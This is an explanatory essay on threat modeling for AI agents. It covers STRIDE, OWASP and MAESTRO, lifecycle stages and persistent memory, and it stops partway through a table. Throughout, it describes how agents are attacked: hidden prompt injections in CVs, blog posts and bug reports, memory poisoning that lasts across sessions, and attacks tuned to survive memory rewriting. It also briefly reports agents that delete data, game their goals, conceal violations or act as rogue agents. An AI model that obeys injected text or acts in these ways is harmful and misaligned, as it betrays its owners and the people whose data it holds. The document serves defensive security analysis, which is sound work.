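# Threat modeling for AI agents across design, deployment, runtime and post-deployment learning

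## What a threat model is and how an AI agent works

Threat modeling is a structured way to identify what a system must protect, which adversaries or failures could harm it, how they could do so, and how to defend against them. A threat model is the resulting description. Much of the practice developed at Microsoft between roughly 1999 and 2012, for programs whose code determines what they do.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, calling tools and observing the results as it works towards a goal. An agent booking a business trip may search the web, read hotel pages, install software and pay with a company card. At nearly every step it reads text written by strangers, and some of it can change what the agent does next.

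### The four questions

Most threat modeling today follows four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), the consultant Adam Shostack explains their wording, which took shape between 2006 and 2014.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams usually answer it with a diagram of the system's components and the data that flows between them. Many people say "building" instead, but Shostack objects because that word encourages a team to analyze the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. "Working on" keeps attention on the part being changed. He concedes that this narrower view can miss threats that arise only from the combination of parts. That limitation is serious for agents, because attacks on them often cross from one component to another.

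The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that people without security training can answer it. Checklists such as STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, help, but people can start without one.

The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a threat, eliminate it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Sometimes the best answer is to drop a feature. Shostack's example is a signup process that collects pictures of identity cards, which the company never uses again but has to guard forever.

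The last question is "Did we do a good job?" It covers whether the team found threats, filed the work and fixed the problems, and whether the exercise was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, uses "good enough" instead of "good". Shostack thinks this helps beginners but draws attention away from long-term results, since "good enough" is hard to assess.

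### Assets, boundaries and sources of harm

An asset is something valuable that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists money, passwords and medical images, along with intangible assets such as customer trust. For the travel agent, the assets include the company card, the traveler's passport details and the accuracy of the agent's memory.

The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses a trust boundary may need to be checked, and sometimes blocked.

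An adversary is the source of a threat. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, uses the word whether or not a person is behind the threat. NIST's glossary entry for *threat source* also includes situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability.

Agents need this wide sense because accidents can cause harm as well as outside attackers. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on the data and tools that agents pick up while running, cites tests in which agents misjudged the side effects of valid tool calls and irreversibly deleted data. An agent can also take actions that nobody authorized. It may satisfy the measure of success while defeating the purpose of that measure, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking, or it may break its constraints and conceal that it did so.

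Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in a security analysis. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, counts deceptive behavior as a security failure only if an adversary induced it, someone implanted it, or others could exploit it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, defines a breach more broadly, to include harmful behavior such as manipulation or unsafe advice even when there is no attack. The broader definition serves an owner better, because a deleted database is gone whether an attacker, a mistake or a badly chosen goal led to the deletion, and limiting what the agent can delete helps in all of these cases.

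### One cycle of an agent

Yang and colleagues use a corporate travel agent as their running example. With a memory added, one cycle goes like this:

1. The agent receives a goal: book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a hotel nearby. Here an employee sets it. Goals can also come from a coordinating program or from other agents, which may belong to someone else.

2. The program around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model receives at this step. It holds the owner's standing instructions, the goal, descriptions of the available tools and records from memory. Outside suppliers may have written the tool descriptions, and a memory record may repeat a web page from last month.

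3. The model produces a plan, or just the next step: search for hotels near the conference. The model itself often comes from an outside company. Its output can also vary between runs on the same input, so Microsoft advises analysts to reason about ranges of behavior, rare but severe failures included.

4. The model emits a tool call, a structured request, and the surrounding program carries it out. Text turns into an effect in the world at this point. The search service belongs to a third party, and so may the tool's code.

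5. The tool returns its result, which includes a blog post. Anyone could have written it. According to the post, one hotel offers a corporate discount through an outside booking service, and a certain software library gives access to it.

6. The agent saves a record to persistent memory, the stored text that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. The record gives the hotel, the discount and the library. A stranger's claim now sits among the agent's own notes.

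7. The result joins the context and the loop starts again. The agent's next step is to download the library and run it, so code by an unknown author executes with whatever access the agent has.

Nobody at the company reviewed the blog, the booking service or the library, and nobody could have listed them in a design document. If the blogger was malicious, they could attack without breaking into anything, by publishing something and waiting for an agent to pick it up. Yang and colleagues call this adversary the "man in the environment", as opposed to the older "man in the middle" who intercepts a connection. They add that an agent's output can come back as its input. An agent that posts a hotel review may read the same review on a later trip and mistake it for independent evidence.

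### Prompt injection, and why models cannot reliably prevent it

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows an attacker's text in its input as an instruction, against the owner's intentions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text through the agent's own input channel, such as a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or email, and so needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

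The same confusion between commands and data underlies SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent it with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the command before any user input arrives, so the database cannot interpret that input as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar and a parser that can tell commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, and predicts the next token. Nothing in that operation marks some tokens as instructions and others as information.

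Developers use special markers to label the parts of the sequence by role: the owner's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models represent roles by these labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical web text wrapped in each of five role labels. Because only the label differed, the probes could learn only how the label affects the activations.

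The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with correct labels and 83% without any labels. When the researchers labeled the entire conversation as user text, the same passages scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so style overrode the label. In three models, text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output still scored between 79% and 88% as user text. An agent encounters this situation when it reads a web page that contains a command.

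A probe shows what information a classifier can extract from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. The link between the probe measurements and the agent's behavior is therefore stronger evidence. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probes measured the least confusion to 70% when they measured the most.

It is less clear whether better models could remove the problem. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space with no enforced separation. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention in that type of architecture, and attacks could still become rarer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language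 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful but says they create no hard boundary. It lists typed regions of context and training on labels as research directions. David C also cautions that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

These positions have similar practical implications for someone designing an agent today. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on that party's behalf. The designer assumes that someone will eventually fool the model and asks what the agent could then do with its access. Limits set in ordinary code outside the model can hold even when the model has been fooled.

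### How agents break the usual assumption

Ordinary threat modeling assumes, usually without stating it, that reviewed code and declared dependencies determine what a system will do. A conventional program names its libraries in advance, and engineers can check each one before release. Its threat model still needs revision. W3C describes threat models as living documents, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto values continuous refinement over a single delivery. But a conventional program usually gains or changes a function only when someone ships a change, which can prompt a review.

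Agents break the assumption in four ways:

- Content that an agent reads while working can redirect it, though no line of code has changed.
- Outside suppliers provide much of what shapes its behavior, and the agent may select some of those tools and libraries itself during a task.
- Persistent memory carries the effects of one session into later ones, so two copies of the same release can behave differently.
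- Some agents modify themselves, making lasting changes to their own weights, instructions, curated memory, tools or structure.

None of these needs a new release, so they don't reliably trigger a review. Microsoft therefore describes threat modeling for AI systems as an ongoing way of thinking about engineering rather than a one-time checklist.

Dividing an agent's life into four stages makes it easier to identify when each problem arises. In design, a team decides what the agent is for, what it will remember and what its tools can do. In deployment, the team chooses the model and other components from suppliers, grants permissions and credentials, and sets up the environment where the agent runs. At runtime, the agent carries out tasks, reading content and calling tools in an environment that other people can change. In post-deployment learning, experience after release causes lasting changes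 in the agent.

The entry stage is when a weakness is introduced, and the harm stage is when its damage appears, which is often later. Suppose the travel agent's designers let it save any claim to memory without recording the claim's source. The entry stage is design. Months later, the agent acts on a false discount it saved from a blog post and sends an employee's card details to a thief. The harm stage is runtime, in a session where the agent read nothing hostile.

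## Methods for modeling threats to agents: by category, layer and stage

A team could list possible threats to an agent indefinitely, so it needs a way of searching that doesn't depend on who takes part. Existing methods divide threats by category, by the part of the system involved, or by the stage at which they arise. Each division makes some threats easy to notice and others easy to miss.

### Categories of threat

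STRIDE takes its name from the initials of its six threat categories. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in the 1990s. Analysts take a diagram of the system and ask which of the six kinds of threat could occur in each part.

The list still fits a simple agent. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a worked example from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, begins with a booking agent that only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in a company database. Someone could impersonate an employee to the agent, which is spoofing, or the agent could have wider access to the database than it needs, which is elevation of privilege. An ordinary program doing the same job would face much the same threats.

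A STRIDE analysis works best when each part of a system has one clear role, so it becomes difficult once an agent calls outside services and makes its own decisions. Such an agent runs as a process, stores data, carries data between other parts and acts much as a user would. It can also be a trusted insider to one program and a potentially hostile outsider to another.

One response is to keep the six categories and reinterpret them, as *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does for AI systems in general. Mauri and Damiani published a different method, also called STRIDE-AI, in 2022. *AegisShield* (2025), a paper on threat modeling with generative AI, describes that earlier method as an adaptation for machine learning.

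| Threat | Usual meaning | Reading in the 2026 STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Imitating a trusted model service to collect users' prompts |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Poisoning the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Losing the records that link an output to its source |
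| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Exhausting it with inputs that are expensive to process |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than allowed | Getting past the model's safety training |

These interpretations suit a model better than an agent. Tampering now refers to training data and model weights, so a false record that an agent saves to its own memory while working has no obvious place.

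The other response is to add a category. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an A to STRIDE for "AI agent-specific attacks", including prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, subverted reasoning and the misuse of memory. An analyst who uses ASTRIDE will at least consider these attacks, but the attacks need different defenses, and putting them in a single category does little to show how they differ. The two adaptations also classify prompt injection differently. ASTRIDE treats it as an agent-specific attack, whereas Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify it as elevation of privilege because they see it as a way past the model's safety training.

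The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, took a more detailed approach in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce ten entries and name a product or incident for six of them:

- **Agent goal hijack:** hidden instructions turn an assistant into a channel for leaking data (EchoLeak).
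- **Tool misuse:** an agent uses legitimate tools destructively (Amazon Q).
- **Identity and privilege abuse:** leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.
- **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** an attacker poisons components that the agent picks up while running (the GitHub MCP exploit).
- **Unexpected code execution:** natural-language input leads to an attacker's code running (AutoGPT).
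- **Memory and context poisoning:** planted information changes behavior long after the original interaction (the Gemini memory attack).
- **Insecure inter-agent communication:** forged messages misdirect groups of agents.
- **Cascading failures:** a false signal spreads through automated pipelines and does more damage as it goes.
- **Human-agent trust exploitation:** confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions.
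- **Rogue agents:** an agent acts on its own account or conceals what it does (Replit).

The list's entries describe different kinds of things. A supply-chain vulnerability is a way into a system, tool misuse is an action, and a cascading failure is a consequence, so one incident can match several entries. This overlap is harmless in a list meant as a reminder, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting incidents.

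MITRE ATLAS is a catalog, run by the US nonprofit MITRE, of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a particular system. A team can draw ideas from ATLAS or the OWASP list, but it still has to describe its own agent and work out which ideas apply.

Baek and colleagues' September 2026 taxonomy describes each of 32 threat families by four sets of labels, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, instead of a single category. S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary through which the compromise enters or spreads, P is the security property it violates, and A is the kind of agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the affected part is reasoning and planning, the boundary may lie between the agent and a tool, and the violated property is authorization.

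Two experiments in the review by Baek and colleagues show why an attack needs more than one label. In one, an attacker altered messages between agents so that the agents gave wrong answers to test questions. In the other, an agent extracted personal data that only another agent held. Both attacks crossed the boundary between agents, but the first corrupted decisions and the second breached confidentiality, so classifying by boundary alone would treat them as the same. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that even the four sets of labels together leave out the order of events.

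### Layers of the system

MAESTRO divides an agent system into its technical layers. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with seven layers and a list of threats for each. Bishop Fox applies them to a more capable version of its booking agent, which buys flights from outside vendors and uses the company's approval process:

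1. **Foundation models.** Too many requests overwhelm the computing capacity behind the agent.
2. **Data operations.** Someone inserts text into a vendor file, and the agent comes to treat that vendor as the company's preferred one.
3. **Agent frameworks.** A compromised open-source library lets an attacker run code on the agent's server.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure.** An attacker takes over the cloud machine, finds the keys to the vendors' booking services and buys flights directly.
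5. **Evaluation and observability.** While looking for a low fare, the agent sends confidential employee data to a vendor.
6. **Security and compliance.** An agent with too many privileges changes travel approvals.
7. **Agent ecosystem.** A vendor's response includes an instruction to skip the approval step, or the agent simply books a flight to the wrong San Jose.

Huang's layered method is more specific than STRIDE, and it covers parts that a diagram of the application may leave out. One threat to the fifth layer, for instance, is that attackers feed false data to the monitoring system so that the security team never sees an incident. Layers also tend to match how companies divide work. Cloud machines and the documents an agent reads are usually maintained by different people, and each group can check its own part.

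The boundaries between the numbered layers are not always clear. The security and compliance layer cuts across all the others. Bishop Fox lists excessive privileges there, but later in the same article it places the agent's unnecessary write access to the approval database in layer four. Two teams could easily file the same weakness under different layers and each assume the other had dealt with it.

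The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three operational domains. Cross-cutting layers cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. Showing which concerns apply to the whole system may reduce the confusion over privileges. However, teams that adopted the first version 16 months earlier have to reclassify their threats.

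### Three meanings of "lifecycle"

Methods that divide threats by time usually call themselves lifecycle methods, but they use the word for processes of very different lengths.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the product life of agents that operate browsers, desktops and other software into four stages. In creation, developers shape what the model learns and which actions it can take. In deployment, someone connects it to real tools, accounts and permissions. Operation is the period of live use, and maintenance covers changes after release to the model, the software it operates or the tools around it.

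*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses six phases of software engineering: specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment and operations. It separates deployment from operations because a company may install a skill once and then run it in many sessions while permissions and policies change.

"Lifecycle" can also mean the steps of a single run. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense system with one protective layer for each of five steps. The steps are initialization, when the agent loads its configuration, plugins and skills; input, when it receives prompts, web pages and tool results; memory, when it manages what it keeps within and beyond the session; decision, when the model forms a plan and chooses tools; and execution, when the agent carries out the plan. Some of these steps repeat many times during a task.

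The remaining meaning is the cycle of self-change, in which an agent acts, keeps something from the experience, changes itself accordingly and starts its next task in the changed form. Neither kind of scheme above fully describes this cycle. Maintenance comes closest, but by that Chen, Liu and colleagues mainly mean updates and drift in the surrounding software. Other researchers map the cycle by pairing each of an agent's modules with each stage of its learning.

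The three processes fit inside one another. A product's operation contains many runs, and each run passes through the five steps. Self-change spans runs, because the agent loads or retrieves in one run what it wrote in another. An agent can therefore change the product during operation without going through any of the earlier engineering phases.

The four stages of design, deployment, runtime and post-deployment learning correspond to these schemes only roughly:

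| Stage | Life of the product | Engineering phases | Steps of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Creation | Specification, design, implementation, testing | None |
| Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Decides what initialization will load |
| Runtime | Operation | Operations | All five |
| Post-deployment learning | Part of maintenance | Part of operations | Changes what later runs load or retrieve |

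Creation also includes training the model. A company that buys its model from a supplier takes no part in that training and first deals with its effects at deployment.

Results can be hard to interpret when they mix lifecycle phases with steps of a run. Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and counted how many addressed each phase, including testing (19) and deployment (7). They also counted execution (19), input (3) and memory (3), which are steps of a run and not among their six phases. The counts add up to 92, so many papers were counted more than once. The low number for deployment is informative, but the counts don't show how research divides across one consistent lifecycle.

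### Separating the entry stage from the harm stage

Dividing threats by stage is useful mainly because it lets an analyst record where a threat enters separately from where it causes harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues make this distinction central to their framework. Suppose an agent recovers badly from an error during live use. Its training may have included too few examples of recovery, someone may have given it overly broad permissions, or an update may have broken something that used to work. The failure looks the same in each case, but different people have to fix it. A team that treats the failure as a reasoning error by the model may correct none of these causes.

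*Clawed and Dangerous* opens with a scenario in which a developer lets a coding agent use the developer's own access to files, commands and the network. The agent reads a bug report that contains hidden instructions, then sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and deletes the project's history. Only ordinary tool calls appear in the log. The agent read the hostile text and did the harm at runtime, but the weakness that made the harm possible was introduced at deployment, when the developer gave the agent far more access than the task required. Removing the excess access would also protect against later hidden instructions, whatever their wording.

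Causes can often be traced far back, so analysts need a rule for choosing the entry stage. Chen, Liu and colleagues assign an issue mainly to the earliest stage at which someone materially introduced it or could still have constrained it. The second half of the rule is more useful in practice. For example, a company can't stop a stranger from writing a malicious skill, but it can refuse to install the skill, so for the company the entry stage is deployment.

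The rule still leaves room for disagreement. Chen, Liu and colleagues count persistent memory as a deployment choice, but a team that builds its own agent may make that choice during design. The researchers describe their framework as a practical aid, not a formal model of causes. A threat model should therefore name both the stage and the particular decision that introduced the weakness.

Later defenses are still necessary even when the entry stage is known. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a user installs a skill with a harmless description and obfuscated instructions in its files. A scan at initialization detects the mismatch, but the evidence is too weak to block the skill, so the scan passes on a warning. During an ordinary programming task, the agent prepares to send a sensitive file to an outside address. A check at the decision step compares this plan with the user's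 request and the earlier warning, and controls at execution block the attempt to read the file. A system that discarded weak evidence after each step would have had to detect the attack from the last action alone.

### One threat under each division

In simplified form, the example of the travel agent's false discount begins when an outsider publishes a false statement and an agent saves it to persistent memory without recording its source. Weeks later, in a session with no hostile content, the agent retrieves the record and takes a harmful action that its permissions allow.

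An analyst using STRIDE would probably call this tampering, since false data has ended up in the agent's memory, and would then reasonably check whether anyone can change the memory without permission. Nobody can in this case, but the attack still works because the agent wrote the record itself with valid access. The OWASP entry on memory and context poisoning describes the attack much better, including the delay, but it doesn't identify the decision that allowed an unsourced claim into memory.

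In MAESTRO, the false record belongs to data operations. The outsider's statement could come under the agent ecosystem, and any excessive permissions under layer four or six. The team learns which components to inspect and whom to ask about them. But this splits one threat into three entries, and the permissions entry describes an agent using access that someone deliberately gave it. Huang asks analysts to study how the layers interact, so a careful team could connect the entries, though the layers alone don't show which event comes first.

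Classified by stage, the attack enters at design, through the decision to save claims without provenance, and causes harm at runtime. Dividing the run into steps also shows that the statement passes from input to memory in one session, and from memory through decision to execution in a later one. A filter on the second session's web pages would therefore find nothing, but a check on what the agent writes to memory could have stopped the attack weeks earlier. Stages don't distinguish kinds of damage, though, so a fraudulent payment is classified the same way as a leaked passport number. They also don't suggest threats, so a team given only the names of the four stages would have to think of memory poisoning on its own.

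A team can get most of the benefit by finding threats with a category list, then recording which components each threat affects, the stage where it enters and the stage where it causes harm. Bishop Fox similarly combines two methods, using STRIDE for the wider system around the agent and MAESTRO for a closer look at the agent.

### Evidence that the methods work

The evidence for the methods above falls well short of a convincing test, in which several teams would model the same agent by different methods while independent attackers looked for real weaknesses. Researchers could then measure how many of these weaknesses each method had found in advance, how many false alarms it had raised, and how much the resulting fixes reduced successful attacks.

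*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, comes closest to a direct comparison of MAESTRO and STRIDE. It first catalogs threats to the protocol using MAESTRO, then runs STRIDE-GPT, a tool that generates STRIDE analyses with a language model, five times on the same system. The input omits MAESTRO's terms and the catalog's titles so that the tool can't copy the answers. A language model then judges which of the catalog's threats each run found. The paper also looks for threats that STRIDE-GPT found but the catalog lacked.

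That design measures how far one method reproduces another's results. A high score would suggest that MAESTRO adds little to STRIDE, and a low one could mean either that STRIDE misses real threats or that the catalog contains unimportant ones. An automated tool is also a poor substitute for an experienced analyst. The authors also considered including STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE but found no public materials for reproducing either analysis.

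Only Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report a reduction in successful attacks. They applied STRIDE-AI to a chatbot in an isolated test environment. The chatbot, built on the Llama-3-8b model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each one three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its task, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. After the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and put labels around email text, the overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

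This shows that two fairly standard defenses helped one chatbot against one set of prompts. It is unclear whether STRIDE-AI was responsible, because nobody assessed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE, the OWASP list or no method at all. The paper also reports no adaptive attacks, though an attacker who knows about the labels can try to imitate them. The figures are approximate, since a reported rate of 85% would be 25.5 of the 30 responses in a category. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they relied on a single sandbox case and that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment.

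Bandara and colleagues trained ASTRIDE's image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated records of system diagrams and their threats, and held some back for validation and testing. Good results on the held-back records show that a model has learned the labels of generated diagrams, which may differ a good deal from a real agent's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues present two case studies of AgentWard and say they did not aim for broad benchmark coverage.

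The evidence is better on which threats researchers have demonstrated. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that attacked agents in experiments and released at least some of their code, data or prompts. Most of the studies concern prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safety restrictions), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Only seven of the 22 tested a defense. Attacks that persist across sessions, failures of human oversight and weaknesses in governance received much less attention. The review excluded studies without public materials, so the whole field may not have the same gaps.

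A threat model based only on demonstrated attacks would be just as uneven, covering hostile web pages in detail but including little about a supervisor who approves too many requests to read any of them properly. A lack of experiments is weak evidence that a threat is unlikely, especially for slow attacks, which take more effort to test. One benchmark in the review, AgentLAB, does separate the planting of a false memory from its later use, as a test of entry and harm stages must.

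Even the demonstrated attacks are hard to compare, because studies define "attack success rate" differently. It can refer to producing prohibited text, choosing a malicious tool or actually changing an outside system. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether the attack changed the model's response, whether it changed the agent's goal, plan or action, and whether it had a verified effect on the system. The criteria in the STRIDE-AI case test the first of these.

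Chen, Wang and colleagues compared 12 representative defense systems with ten properties that they think a production platform needs. Eleven controlled tool use in some way, but none protected the integrity of persistent memory, although researchers had already demonstrated memory poisoning. Their literature search ended in March 2026, and AgentWard does check changes to memory files. They also found that none of ten benchmarks measured how long recovery takes after an attack. Sorting research by phase exposed these gaps, which is a benefit of the stage view, but a different one from helping a team find threats in its own agent.

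### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

In March 2026, companies, trade associations and researchers answered a request from NIST for advice on securing agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes more than 80 of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Respondents most often said that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than create a parallel one. The summary lists Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the supporters of this approach but gives no exact count.

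The case for extension is partly about cost, because organizations already have staff, audits and contracts built around NIST's documents. New requirements burden small firms more, and one association of app developers warned that guidance written for the largest companies could shut small ones out. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it. Many respondents would also have to comply with whatever NIST writes, so their preference for familiar rules is partly self-interested.

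Huang argues that existing threat-modeling methods deal poorly with unpredictable decisions, goals that drift from their purpose, attacks on machine learning, and interactions among agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, similarly argues that STRIDE, PASTA (a seven-stage method centered on business risk), and OWASP's list for language models cannot follow a threat through memory, planning, and tool use.

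Missing topics alone are a weak argument for a new framework, since a team can add them to an old one. Huang himself describes MAESTRO as expanding the categories of STRIDE and other methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues make a stronger argument, that agents undermine four assumptions of conventional security engineering: that a team can specify acceptable behavior in advance, that testing before release can serve as a meaningful gate, that compromise is exceptional, and that authority passes between clearly identified parties. They conclude that extending conventional controls will not be enough.

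Most of the respondents to NIST would accept much of this diagnosis. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the filings also treat agents as categorically different from ordinary software and chatbots, because they combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps of independent action. The filings and *Clawed and Dangerous* also recommend many of the same controls: least privilege, isolation, fixed checks outside the model, and the ability to undo damage. The two disputes differ somewhat, because NIST's documents mostly cover how to manage risks and which controls to apply, whereas STRIDE and MAESTRO help organizations find threats.

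A team that already uses STRIDE has little reason to abandon it, because there is no good evidence that a new method finds more threats. The team does need to add agent-specific threats, record the stages at which each threat enters and causes harm, and continue the analysis after release. It can do all of this within its existing process.

However, adding to existing rules isn't always enough. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the US government's definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. If an agent deletes a database using access its owner granted, there may be no intruder and no breach of access rules to report. An organization that revises its threat model only after an official incident could therefore fail to revise it when the need is clearest.

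## Design: memory that persists between sessions

A team can design an agent to forget everything when a session ends. The travel agent would then have to ask for an employee's seat preference on every trip, but a lie it read in one session could not cause harm in a later one. Tian, Zhang and colleagues observe in *InjecMEM* (2026), however, that memory is becoming a default part of deployed agents. A team that includes it has to decide what the agent may save and which sources it may trust when saving. These decisions largely determine how much damage one hostile web page can do.

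### How a single injection becomes lasting

A prompt injection normally ends with the session, when the surrounding program discards the context containing the hostile text. Memory lets the text outlast the session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process with two operations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the memory system runs a search ρ over the existing memory Mₜ₋₁ for records relevant to the user's request xₜ, and adds the result cₜ to the agent's context. After the session, it runs an update U, which revises memory using the session's log τₜ, including the web pages and tool results the agent read. If the agent reads a hostile page in session 5, the update can copy a claim from that page into memory, and the search can return it in session 6 or session 60 without any further action by the attacker.

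The claim can also lead to new false records. Suppose the travel agent retrieves the false hotel discount and books through the outside service. The next update may then use the log of that booking to save the service as the company's usual way to book in Berlin. The new record describes the agent's own experience and no longer mentions a blog. *Zombie Agents* (2026) presents an attack that uses self-reinforcing injections of this kind to keep control of an agent across sessions, even though the agent cuts off old context and retrieves only relevant records.

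### The path of one record

The false discount can enter memory only if the design lets the agent save that kind of claim. Restricting memory to users' preferences gives less protection than it seems to if the agent decides what counts as a preference. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to save a made-up fact about its user. A blogger could similarly cause the agent to record the outside booking service as the employee's preference.

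The model may also lack the information it needs to judge a source. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint on a travel assistant with a separate browsing tool. The tool downloaded a page, and another program extracted all of its text, visible and hidden, and passed it to the model, which could not tell that some of the text was hidden from human readers. The assistant saved a fake travel provider as a useful fact and later recommended it.

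Users, tools, other agents and any program with access to the memory files can all influence what is stored in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels for writing to memory and nine weaknesses that make them exploitable. The weaknesses lie in the model's capabilities, its standing instructions and the architecture around it, so a better model would fix only some of them.

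Many memory systems store facts or summaries that a language model writes from the session instead of the original text. This rewriting can drop the source of a claim, so that "a blogger claims there is a discount" becomes "this hotel offers a discount". It also sometimes removes an attack by accident. In the MemoryDojo tests, Mem0, a system that extracts facts, kept some version of the planted text in 61% of runs, while four other systems kept it in at least 98%. But *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms* (2026) presents an attack that optimizes the hostile text to survive extraction and rewriting.

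A stored record has no effect on the agent until a search returns it. In the same tests, the Graphiti system stored the poison nearly every time but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the exact text, but its search returned only short facts about relationships, which did not include the poison. Attackers can also write records so that the search returns them. Tian and colleagues combine a command with text that makes the record match a chosen topic, and they can plant it in one interaction. The agent still answers questions on other topics normally, so a general test may miss the attack.

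Once retrieved, the record joins the agent's context, where both its content and its position can affect what the model does. If the program places memories among the owner's standing instructions, the model may well obey them. In June 2026, Microsoft recommended treating each retrieval as a risk decision and checking the record again for relevance, freshness and tampering, because a record that was safe to store can become misleading later.

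When agents or users share memory, an attack on one can harm the others. An agent that reads another agent's memory takes on its errors. If ten employees share the travel agent's memory, the blogger can affect all ten by misleading it in one employee's session. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes "trust laundering", in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data and becomes very hard to trace.

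Deletion may come too late or miss some of the poison. When the A-MEM system retrieved poison in the MemoryDojo tests, about 40% of the affected sessions included a record that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. Deleting only the original would have missed these records. Researchers have also done little work on cleaning up after an attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) cataloged 452 safeguards against all kinds of attack on agents, and classified 14 as repairing a compromised state and two as supporting recovery.

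### Estimating reach

The reach of a poisoned record is roughly the number of later sessions that will retrieve it:

reach = later sessions before deletion × chance of retrieval in each session

Suppose ten employees each use the travel agent twice a week, 50 weeks a year, and each session has a 30% chance of retrieving the false discount. The team could make records expire after four weeks, give each employee a separate memory, or do both.

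| Design | Later sessions | Expected retrievals |
|---|---|---|
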